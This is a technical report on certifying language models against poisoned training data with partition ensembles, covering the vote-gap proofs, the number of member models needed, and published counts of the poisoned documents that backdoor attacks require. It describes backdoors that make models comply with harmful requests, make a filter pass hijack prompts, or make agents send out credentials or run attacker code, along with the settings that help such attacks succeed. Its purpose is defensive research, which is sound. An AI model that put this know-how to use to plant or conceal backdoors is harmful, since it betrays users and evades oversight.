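# The cost of certifying language models against realistic numbers of poisoned training examples

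## What is a partition ensemble, and what does its certificate promise?

A partition ensemble is a group of machine-learning models that share no training data and vote on each answer. It is designed to resist an attacker who slips harmful examples into the training data. Each of those examples can influence only one model, so a handful of them cannot overturn a lopsided vote. A certificate is a mathematical proof, based on this limit, that a particular answer would have been the same without the attacker's examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method for image classifiers, and researchers have since begun to apply it to large language models.

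### Poisoned data and backdoors

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, which comes first and takes the most computing power, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of pretraining examples in the billions or trillions, far more than anybody could read and check.

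Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes an easy attack on datasets that are just lists of web addresses, in which an attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content. Fine-tuning data can be exposed too, since developers often gather it from many outside contributors.

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoned example is one training item that an attacker has inserted or altered, and in pretraining it is usually called a poisoned document. The poisoning budget, written r, is the number of poisoned examples that an attacker controls. NIST traces the first known case of data poisoning to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay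 in less than a day, and Microsoft took it offline.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In BadNets (2017), the first published attack of this kind, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The behaviour can also be an action. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer by poisoning only the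 pretraining data. An ordinary-looking file path was enough to trigger it. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so the usual evaluations can easily miss the backdoor.

### Tests and proofs

Most defences against poisoning are empirical, which means they are judged by how many known attacks they stop. Some filter out suspicious training examples, while others try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model or inspect the model for signs of tampering. NIST notes weaknesses in all of these approaches. For instance, filtering works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and trigger reconstruction generally assumes a fixed pattern. A more serious problem is that an attacker can study a published defence and design an attack that evades it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar,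 Gosch and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases in which heuristic defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

A certificate proves that a model's answer to one input will stay the same under every poisoning attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The largest budget for which this is proven is called the certified radius. The radius is only a lower bound, so a real attack may need many more poisoned examples to change the answer, and the proof doesn't show how many more. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call partition ensembles the current state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

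### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

The defender begins by choosing the number of models, S, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning any piece of data into a whole number. Dividing that number by S leaves a remainder, and the remainder decides which part of the data, or shard, the example belongs to. In symbols, with D for the training data and h for the hash, shard i is

$$P_i = \{\, t \in D : h(t) \equiv i \pmod S \,\}.$$

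For images, Levine and Feizi simply used the sum of the pixel values as the hash.

The rule can be almost anything, provided it depends only on the example itself, not on its position, the other examples or the size of the dataset. Suppose the defender instead lined the documents up and cut the line into S equal blocks. One extra document at the front would push one document across each boundary, so every block would change and a single poisoned document would affect all S models. Under the hash rule, the extra document lands in one shard and the other shards stay unchanged.

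Next the defender trains one model on each shard. These are the member models. Training normally involves chance, in the random starting weights and in the order of the examples, and chance would spoil the argument, because a model could then come out differently even though its own shard had not changed. So Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each shard and fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. The same shard then always produces the same model. (They used the shard's index as its seed. Giving every shard the same seed would also be sound, but different seeds make the models' outputs less correlated, which they found slightly better for accuracy.)

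Finally, every member model receives the input and votes, and the ensemble returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule breaks ties.

If an attacker inserts r examples, each lands in one shard, so at most r shards change. The other shards yield the same models as before, and those models cast the same votes. With 1,000 shards and ten poisoned examples, at least 990 votes stay the same. The proof assumes the worst about the other ten, which is that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a member model's vote. Switching a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so a lead of more than 2r votes is always safe.

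This argument doesn't depend on what kind of model the members are or how they learn, so it applies even to deep neural networks, whose training is otherwise very hard to reason about. It is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that a single bad example can corrupt the member trained on it, when in practice one bad example in a shard of hundreds will often change nothing.

### What the guarantee covers

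The attacker in this setting may make any r insertions or deletions, and the inserted examples may contain anything. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may hash to a different shard, which would change two member models.

The certificate does not depend on keeping anything secret from the attacker. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the method to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They assume an attacker who knows the model architecture, the dataset, the order of training and all the settings. An attacker who also knows the hash function can craft poisoned examples that fall into chosen shards, but the certificate still holds because its proof already covers the case where every poisoned example affects a different member model.

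The defender does not need a clean copy of the data, which nobody has for the web. The theorem compares two datasets that differ by at most r changes, and it holds whichever of the two is poisoned. Suppose a dataset contains 40 poisoned documents, unknown to the defender, and the ensemble trained on it answers a prompt with a certified radius of 60. An ensemble trained on the same data without those 40 documents would have given the same answer. The defender does have to assume a limit on how many changes the attacker could have made, and the certificate is only as useful as that assumption is realistic.

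Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, say the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained on unpoisoned data. The member models vote on the input with its trigger included, so the usual count applies. Ghitu and Wicker are more guarded and list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open. The two positions seem compatible because each certificate covers a single input. The defender can compute the radius of a triggered prompt without recognising the trigger, but finding large radii on a thousand ordinary prompts doesn't show that prompts with an unknown trigger would also have large radii.

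The certificate promises only that poisoning has not changed the ensemble's answer, which may still be wrong if the ensemble would have been wrong when trained on clean data. It does not protect against prompts written to defeat a finished model's safeguards. It also covers only the data that the defender has partitioned. If all the member models start from one pretrained base and the defender partitions only the fine-tuning examples, poison in the pretraining data can affect every member.

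Text adds a further complication because a language model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. A stability certificate proves that the answer cannot change within the budget, which is often stricter than necessary for text. A reply about cleaning a kitchen counter, for example, can begin in many harmless ways, and the worry is that it will recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore add a validity certificate, which proves that an attacker within the budget cannot cause one specified harmful output.

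### The first results, on digits and photographs

Levine and Feizi tested their method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They could certify the correct answer for at least half of the test images against 509 insertions or deletions on MNIST, but at most nine on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Shards | Average images per shard | Accuracy of member models | Accuracy of ensemble | Radius certified for half the test images |
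|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

(The last row has no radius because Levine and Feizi counted an image only if the ensemble also classified it correctly, and this ensemble was right less than half the time.)

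These are small networks from 2020, so their accuracies are not current, and the pattern matters more. The first and last rows make the fairest comparison because each member model in both learned from about 50 images. Accuracy was 77% on digits but only 23% on photographs, where random guessing would give 10%. The voting rule and the proof were identical, so the difference comes from how much a model can learn about each task from so little data.

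Accuracy matters because the certificate depends on a wide lead in the vote, which requires many models to agree, but the individual models can be weak. With 3,000 shards, the digit models were individually right only half the time, yet the ensemble reached 93% accuracy because correct votes all went to one digit while mistakes were spread over the other nine. On CIFAR-10, the models became too weak to produce a wide lead as the number of shards grew. Going from 50 shards to 250 raised the maximum possible radius, which is half the number of models, from 25 to 125, but the radius that Levine and Feizi certified fell from nine to five. In their test on about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs, doubling the shards from 50 to 100 cut the certified radius from 20 to four.

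So adding models helps only while each one still has enough data to learn from. Wang and Feizi later proposed a rule of thumb for estimating how many models a defender can use without losing accuracy, which is to divide the size of the dataset by the amount of data the task needs. By this estimate, a defender with a hard task and a modest dataset can use very few.

Levine and Feizi also considered a weaker attacker, who can change the training images' labels but not the images. Because the images can be trusted, all the member models can share visual features learned from the whole unlabelled collection. With 1,000 shards of CIFAR-10, and still only about 50 labels each, the accuracy of the member models rose from 23% to 76%, and half the test images had a certified radius of at least 392 label changes. This radius is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the attackers differ.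 But the rise in accuracy suggests that a small shard can be enough when models build on earlier training, as they do when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model. The shared starting point must itself be free of poison.

A radius of nine would be of little use for language models. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The digit classifiers had certified radii well above 250, but they used thousands of tiny networks on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. What would it take to certify a language model against a few hundred poisoned documents?

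## How many models must vote to certify a given number of poisoned examples?

Certifying an answer against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 member models, and 501 is enough only if they all give the same answer. The number needed rises quickly as the vote becomes more divided.

### From votes to a certified radius

Suppose the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap by two. (Switching a vote from some third answer to the runner-up would shrink it by only one. Backing the third-placed answer doesn't help the attacker either, because it starts further behind.) After $r$ such changes the winner still has at least $n_1 - r$ votes and the runner-up has at most $n_2 + r$. The winner stays ahead if

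$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad n_1 - n_2 \ge 2r + 1.$$

If 501 models split 400 to 60 between the top two answers, with the other 41 votes scattered, the gap of 340 votes certifies the top answer against 169 poisoned examples, because each example can narrow the gap by at most two votes. With 170, an attacker could tie the two answers at 230 votes each.

The tie-breaking rule then decides. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and give a tie to the one with the lower number. If that is the original winner, it survives the tie and the radius is 170. Their theorem handles both cases by giving one extra vote to any rival $c'$ that would win a tie against the winner $c$:

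$$\text{radius} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is one if the rival has the lower number and zero otherwise, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Tie-breaking matters only when the gap is even, and it changes the certified number of poisoned examples by at most one. Ghitu and Wicker use the plain $2r+1$ rule, which is safe however ties are broken. The figures below are based on the same rule.

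The rule pessimistically assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different shard and that one such example is enough for the attacker to control a model's vote. The first assumption raises the number of models needed fairly little. If 250 poisoned documents fell at random among 501 shards, they would hit about 197 shards on average, and the other 50 or so documents would land in shards already hit. An attacker who knows the hash function can avoid these repeats. Wang and Feizi propose a hash with randomly chosen weights that makes this harder, but a defender who relied on it would need only about a fifth fewer models, and the guarantee would become probabilistic.

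Assuming that one poisoned example controls a vote probably raises the number of models needed by much more. Mohgaonkar and colleagues try to reduce that number by working out how many changed labels each member model can withstand. Without knowing this about the individual models, nobody can improve on $2r+1$, because an attacker who controlled one vote per example could force a tie with half as many poisoned examples as there are votes in the gap.

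### How large the ensemble must be

The gap can never exceed the number of votes, so even a unanimous ensemble needs

$$S \ge 2r + 1.$$

Read in the other direction, this is a ceiling: $S$ models can certify at most $(S-1)/2$ poisoned examples, however good the models are. Twenty models stop at nine, because a tenth switched vote would turn 11 to 9 into 10 to 10. Five hundred models, the number Ghitu and Wicker trained in their largest experiment, stop at 249, one short of 250. Levine and Feizi give the ceiling as $S/2$, which an ensemble with an even number of models reaches only if the vote is unanimous and a tie would go to the winner. (Papers also differ in what they call the radius. Ghitu and Wicker define it as the smallest budget that could change the answer, which is one more than the largest budget that provably can't.)

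Real ensembles are often not unanimous. Writing the gap as a share of all votes, the vote margin $m$, gives

$$S \ge \frac{2r+1}{m}.$$

| Poisoning budget (r) | Gap needed, in votes | Models needed if unanimous (m = 1) | Models needed at m = 0.5 | Models needed at m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 19 | 38 | 95 |
| 100 | 201 | 201 | 402 | 1,005 |
| 250 | 501 | 501 | 1,002 | 2,505 |
| 2,500 | 5,001 | 5,001 | 10,002 | 25,005 |

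With only two possible answers, a margin of 0.5 is a split of 75% to 25%, and a margin of 0.2 is 60% to 40%. With more possible answers, the winner may need fewer votes for the same margin: 55% to 5% is also a margin of 0.5, if no other answer gets more than 5%. Halving the margin increases the number of models needed by as much as doubling the number of poisoned examples does.

Which column is realistic depends on the task and the ensemble. Doubling Levine and Feizi's radii and dividing by the number of models gives the margins. For half of their handwritten digits, the margin was at least about 0.75 with 1,200 models, but about 0.34 with 3,000. On the harder colour photographs, the corresponding margin was a little under 0.4 with 50 models and about 0.04 with 250.

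Because $m$ falls as the shards shrink, a defender can't measure it on a small ensemble and use that value to calculate how many models a larger radius needs. At a margin of 0.04, a radius of 250 would take about 12,500 models, and each would train on four of the 50,000 photographs.

Language models don't always vote unanimously either. Ghitu and Wicker trained an ensemble of 20 models on human preference data for each of three small language models. Certifying the first token of a reply against nine poisoned examples requires a gap of 19 votes, so all 20 models must agree. With the plain vote count, they could certify the first token for 46% of prompts with OLMo-1B, 23% with Qwen1.5-4B and 10% with Gemma2-2B.

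At the other extreme, Levine and Feizi used 13,007 models, one for each training image, to tell handwritten ones from sevens. They certified every correctly classified test image against 5,952 changed labels, or 46% of the training set, which is close to the ceiling of one half. But this worked because the images fall into two clusters even without labels, so one label is nearly all a model needs to tell which cluster is which.

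### What counts as one poisoned example

The table counts insertions and deletions, so replacing a document counts as two changes. A defender may therefore need a radius of 500, and at least 1,001 models, to certify against 250 replaced documents.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) tested partition ensembles on a malware detector with 600,000 training files, of which the attacker altered 0.1%, or 600. Because of this doubling, *PECAN* required a radius of 1,200. Under the plain rule, the gap must then be at least 2,401 of the paper's 3,000 votes, a margin of about 0.8.

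A defender can avoid the doubling by choosing a hash that ignores whatever the attacker can alter. For attacks on labels, Levine and Feizi assigned images to shards without using the labels, so a changed label affects only one model. A similar approach should work for web text. An attacker who buys an expired domain and rewrites its pages changes the text but not the addresses, so if the hash uses only the address, the old and new versions of a page belong to the same shard and the rewritten page counts once.

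When the hash uses the text, all exact copies of a document land in the same shard, so an attacker who posts one document a thousand times can still change only one vote. Reaching 250 models requires 250 documents that differ at least slightly.

### Each prompt has its own certificate

The gap in the formula is calculated separately for each prompt, so the radius varies from prompt to prompt. The same 501 models may all give the same answer about the capital of France, which yields a radius of 250, and split almost evenly on a question about tax law, which yields a radius near zero. A published median radius summarizes the prompts that the researchers tested and does not guarantee any radius for other prompts.

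Once the models have voted, though, finding the radius takes almost no further computation. A system can compute it for each prompt as it arrives, and decline to answer or call in a person when the radius is too small.

The ensemble may already be poisoned when its votes are counted. The proof still holds, but the defender needs more models. Suppose 501 models would all have given the right answer if trained on clean data, and an attacker uses 250 poisoned documents to switch 250 of them to the same wrong answer. The right answer still wins by 251 to 250, as the proof guarantees, but the defender sees a margin of only one vote, which is too small to certify the result against even one poisoned document.

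To certify its answer during an attack, the system must still have a gap of $2r+1$ after the attacker has removed $2r$, so the clean ensemble must start with a gap of $4r+1$. For 250 poisoned documents, that requires at least 1,001 models instead of 501. With fewer models, an attacker within the budget may be unable to change the answer but can still make the system abstain. The PECAN paper warns of such attacks on availability and suggests a fallback, such as human review, when the ensemble abstains.

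### Prompts that contain a trigger

A backdoor is designed to leave a model's answers to ordinary prompts unchanged, so votes on those prompts are a poor measure of its effect. If an attacker has backdoored 400 of 1,001 models, all 1,001 may still agree on an ordinary prompt, giving a certified radius of 500. With the trigger added, the vote becomes 601 to 400 and the radius falls to 100. If the attacker has backdoored 600 models, the radius on the ordinary prompt can still be 500, but on the triggered prompt the attacker's answer wins by 600 to 401, with a certified radius of 99. This certificate is valid because it only rules out the possibility that 99 or fewer poisoned examples produced the result, and the attacker used 600.

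Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, in *BagFlip*, write down the difference between resisting poison alone and resisting poison together with a trigger. Let $A(D, x)$ be the answer to prompt $x$ after training on clean data $D$, let $D'$ be the poisoned data, and let $x_t$ be the same prompt with the trigger added. Full protection against a backdoor means that the poisoned ensemble answers the triggered prompt as the clean ensemble would have answered the ordinary one, $A(D', x_t) = A(D, x)$. It helps to split this into two steps:

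$$A(D', x_t) = A(D, x_t) \quad\text{and}\quad A(D, x_t) = A(D, x).$$

A wide enough voting margin on the triggered prompt proves the equation on the left. No vote count can prove the one on the right, that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

Wang and Feizi claim that partition ensembles cover backdoors, provided that the right-hand equation holds. Ghitu and Wicker don't assume this equation. They treat a trigger as a possible result of poisoning, not as an extra power of the attacker, so they don't claim to certify against triggers.

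The PECAN experiments provide numbers for both equations. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by altering 0.2% of the images in two datasets and 0.1% of the files in the malware set. They then ran plain Deep Partition Aggregation and had it abstain whenever the radius was too small to cover the attack.

| Task | Test inputs | Correct, with a certificate | Abstained | Fooled by the trigger, despite a certificate |
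|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs, two classes | Ordinary | 70.0% | 23.5% | – |
| Colour photographs, two classes | Triggered | 24.6% | 69.2% | 6.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 74.9% | 20.3% | – |
| Handwritten digits | Triggered | 80.9% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
| Malware detection | Ordinary | 79.1% | 5.2% | – |
| Malware detection | Triggered | 41.9% | 24.2% | 33.9% |

Testing only on ordinary inputs can greatly overstate how often an ensemble can certify its answer when the trigger is present. For photographs, the ensemble could certify its answer on about 77% of ordinary images but only 31% of those with the trigger. For digits, the trigger made almost no difference, presumably because the few altered images in any one shard seldom created a working backdoor.

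The malware result is more worrying, since a third of the triggered malware was classified as harmless and those classifications were certified. The proof still applied because the attack was within the certified budget, so an ensemble trained on clean files would have misclassified the same triggered files. The assumption that the trigger has no effect on clean models was therefore false. The trigger copies features typical of harmless software, which was evidently enough to fool models even without poison.

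How safe the assumption is for a language model probably depends on the trigger. A meaningless string of characters is unlikely to get a clean model to help with a harmful request, but a trigger written as persuasive text might.

PECAN removes the assumption by adding another proof. For each member model, it tries to prove that no trigger up to a stated size could change the model's output. If the proof fails, the model abstains. The certificate then assumes that an attacker could turn every abstention into a vote against the winner. This cut the share of triggered malware that got through from 33.9% to 2.2%, but the ensemble abstained on 56% of ordinary files, up from 5%. The extra proofs are also slow. With one of the stronger methods, checking a single small photograph against 100 image classifiers took 42 minutes.

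### Replies longer than one token

A language model's reply is a series of votes, one for each token, rather than the single vote assumed so far. Ghitu and Wicker show that the radius of a stability certificate for the whole reply is the smallest radius among its tokens. Suppose each of the first ten tokens has a radius of at least 30. An attacker with 30 poisoned examples can't change the first token, so the models vote on the second after the same first token. The attacker can't change the second either, and the same reasoning applies through the tenth. But if the fourth token has a radius of three, the radius for the whole reply drops to three, because a different fourth token could change everything after it.

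A poisoned model votes on every token, so the attacker doesn't have to divide the budget among them. The defender needs a wide gap in the votes at every token, even where the models could reasonably choose between several words that mean the same thing. With Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles of 20, the plain vote count certified the first token against one poisoned example for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. However, it certified an average of only about six tokens in a row from the start of the reply. Against nine poisoned examples, that average was half a token or less.

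## How many poisoned documents does a real attack need?

Published attacks have needed from about 15 examples to about half a million documents, depending on what the attacker wants the model to do and when in training the poisoned data is introduced. The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. There is less evidence on backdoors that do more damage, and most of it points to larger numbers.

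### Counts and percentages

Until recently, researchers usually stated a poisoning budget as a percentage of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on backdoors, summarizes a leading example from 2024. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three out of four planted behaviours survived later training, and 0.001% was enough for a backdoor that makes the model's output useless. But as Souly and colleagues point out, every model in those experiments was trained on the same amount of text, regardless of its size. The results therefore couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of documents mattered.

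The number of models a partition ensemble needs depends heavily on whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage means more documents as models grow. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. By the $2r+1$ rule, certifying against that many takes at least 310,000 models. If the attacker instead needs 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, the minimum stays at 501 models, and each model gets more data as the corpus grows. Certification is therefore easier when the count is constant, although that case is worse for anyone training a single large model.

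Percentages can also be hard to convert into a number of poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% after poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, which teach a model to decline harmful requests. That would be 200 examples in a set of 10,000 refusals and 2,000 in a set of 100,000. If the attack's success depends on the count, the 2% figure doesn't apply to datasets of other sizes.

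Some kinds of damage do depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the loss of quality in a model's predictions of ordinary, clean text follows an approximate power law in the poisoned share of the data. A plausible explanation is that an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean data, whereas a backdoor affects inputs that the clean data hardly ever contain. The counts below are all for targeted changes in behaviour.

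### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for making good use of computing power. To separate the effect of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, which produced 72 models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

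The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. By contrast, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

The researchers gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

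The effect appeared consistently, but its strength varied. Anthropic, an AI company, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In its published curves for 250 documents, the smallest model ends with a rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the four curves are hard to tell apart. So 250 may be close to the minimum that works on the smallest model, and 500 looks more reliable for an attacker.

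The study trained no models with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the threshold is known only to lie somewhere in that range. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. A total of 125 might still not be enough, because in a run with only that many, the last of them would come late in training, when each example usually changes the model less. But a defender can't rule out that 125 would be enough. Certifying against 125 takes 251 models, compared with 501 for 250.

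A second set of experiments tested a more structured behaviour, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with 0.1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update), perhaps because the model then makes fewer updates on poisoned data.

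They also resumed training at three different points, the last almost at the end of pretraining. Four fully poisoned batches were enough each time, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. An attack that spread the poison across more batches would probably need fewer examples, but the result is still a reason not to treat 250 as a constant for all behaviours.

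Anthropic says it is unknown how far the pattern extends beyond 13 billion parameters. It adds that earlier work found backdoors harder to plant when they produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training than when they produce gibberish.

### Counts for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and an attacker also needs fewer poisoned examples to implant simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German when the prompt contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

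They ran a similar test on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. This time the poisoned examples trained a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The amount of clean data again made little difference. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the triggered requests while still refusing those without a trigger.

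To see how weak the effect of dataset size was, they had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with $n$ examples in total and $r$ of them poisoned, it found

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,r}}.$$

Setting the success rate to some target $a$ and taking logarithms twice gives the number of poisoned examples that the attacker needs:

$$r = \frac{\ln \ln (n/2) - \ln \ln (1/a)}{\ln (1/0.9)}.$$

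The number of poisoned examples needed depends on dataset size only through a logarithm of a logarithm, so it grows very slowly as the dataset grows. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five to the number needed, whatever the target.

The formula estimates this slope better than it estimates the level. As printed, it puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs reached it at 50 to 90. Rounding in the 0.9 may explain the gap. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well within the range they tested. The formula they fitted to the Pythia pretraining runs doesn't contain $n$.

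The learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch changes the model, had a much larger effect than the amount of data. OpenAI lets customers multiply its default learning rate by a chosen factor. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% with a factor of one, but only 20 with a factor of 16. The defender can therefore partly control how many poisoned examples an attack needs, although a low learning rate also slows the learning the defender wants.

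*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar threshold for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. About 50 poisoned examples were enough for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The attack's success rate levelled off at up to about 80%. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to react to the trigger but mostly stopped before producing anything harmful. A model can therefore learn to recognise a trigger from fewer poisoned examples than it takes to make it produce harmful answers, and the gap depends on how well the developer has trained it to refuse.

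Many developers now fine-tune with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable matrices added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Training this way takes far fewer computing resources. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters for a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The trigger made the filter label hostile prompts as harmless. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ten poisoned examples had no effect, 15 gave a 31% success rate, and 25 gave 100%, alongside 546 clean ones. On a model with 7 billion parameters, five poisoned examples gave 58%, and the rate reached 100% by 15.

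These numbers varied with the adapter size and the trigger phrase. With a smaller adapter (rank 8 instead of 16), 25 examples gave only 53% success on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the filter worked just as well on ordinary prompts. Changing the trigger phrase instead lowered the rate to 79%.

An adapter for an agent needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that, once triggered, carries out the user's request but also sends the user's credentials to the attacker. They made 161 training runs, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their threshold of 90% success, and success became common from about 1,000. The percentage of poisoned data was not a useful predictor of success,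 and the attack could fail even when nearly half of the data was poisoned.

The agent adapter takes 1,000 examples and the filter adapter only 25, probably mainly because the agent has to learn a harder behaviour. The filter only has to change a one-word verdict, while the agent has to issue an additional command correctly in the middle of other work. But the two studies also differ in their models, learning rates and length of training, and Lelle counted partial successes that Pallakonda and colleagues would have recorded as failures. No experiment has isolated the effect of the behaviour.

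Thresholds like these are also imprecise. At one setting near the threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues ran the same training with four seeds and got attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A defender therefore can't be confident that an attack with slightly fewer poisoned documents than the usual threshold will fail.

Too much poison, on the other hand, can expose the attack. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also went off without the trigger: only seven of 27 stayed quiet on at least 98% of ordinary prompts, compared with 31 of 36 when the clean examples were at least as numerous. (The attacker in *SilentCall* publishes the model and controls all of its training, so no ensemble would help against that attacker. The counts are still useful as a guide to what a malicious contributor to someone else's dataset would need.)

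### Backdoors that must survive later training

A backdoor planted through web text must also survive the extensive fine-tuning that developers do before anyone uses a model. Souly and colleagues tested this for the language-switching backdoor by training poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia.

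This is encouraging for defenders, but the test made their task easier than it would be in practice. The clean examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to counter. The researchers also didn't test the gibberish backdoor this way, so it is still unknown whether the 250-document attack would survive in a finished product. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes other backdoors that withstood safety training, especially in the largest models, although the researchers in that work had trained the behaviour in deliberately.

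Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents through three more stages of training on only clean data. The attack succeeded if the finished agent issued a command that downloads and runs the attacker's code. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path, which could appear in a user's own request.

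In the main experiments, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus was poison. Hu and colleagues don't give the number of poisoned documents, but their run at 0.01% contained 50,000, so 0.1% should be about 500,000. The table shows the results for the two larger models after all the clean training. The rows with 500,000 poisoned documents are averages over three seeds, and the others are single runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Corpus, in tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
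|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
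| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
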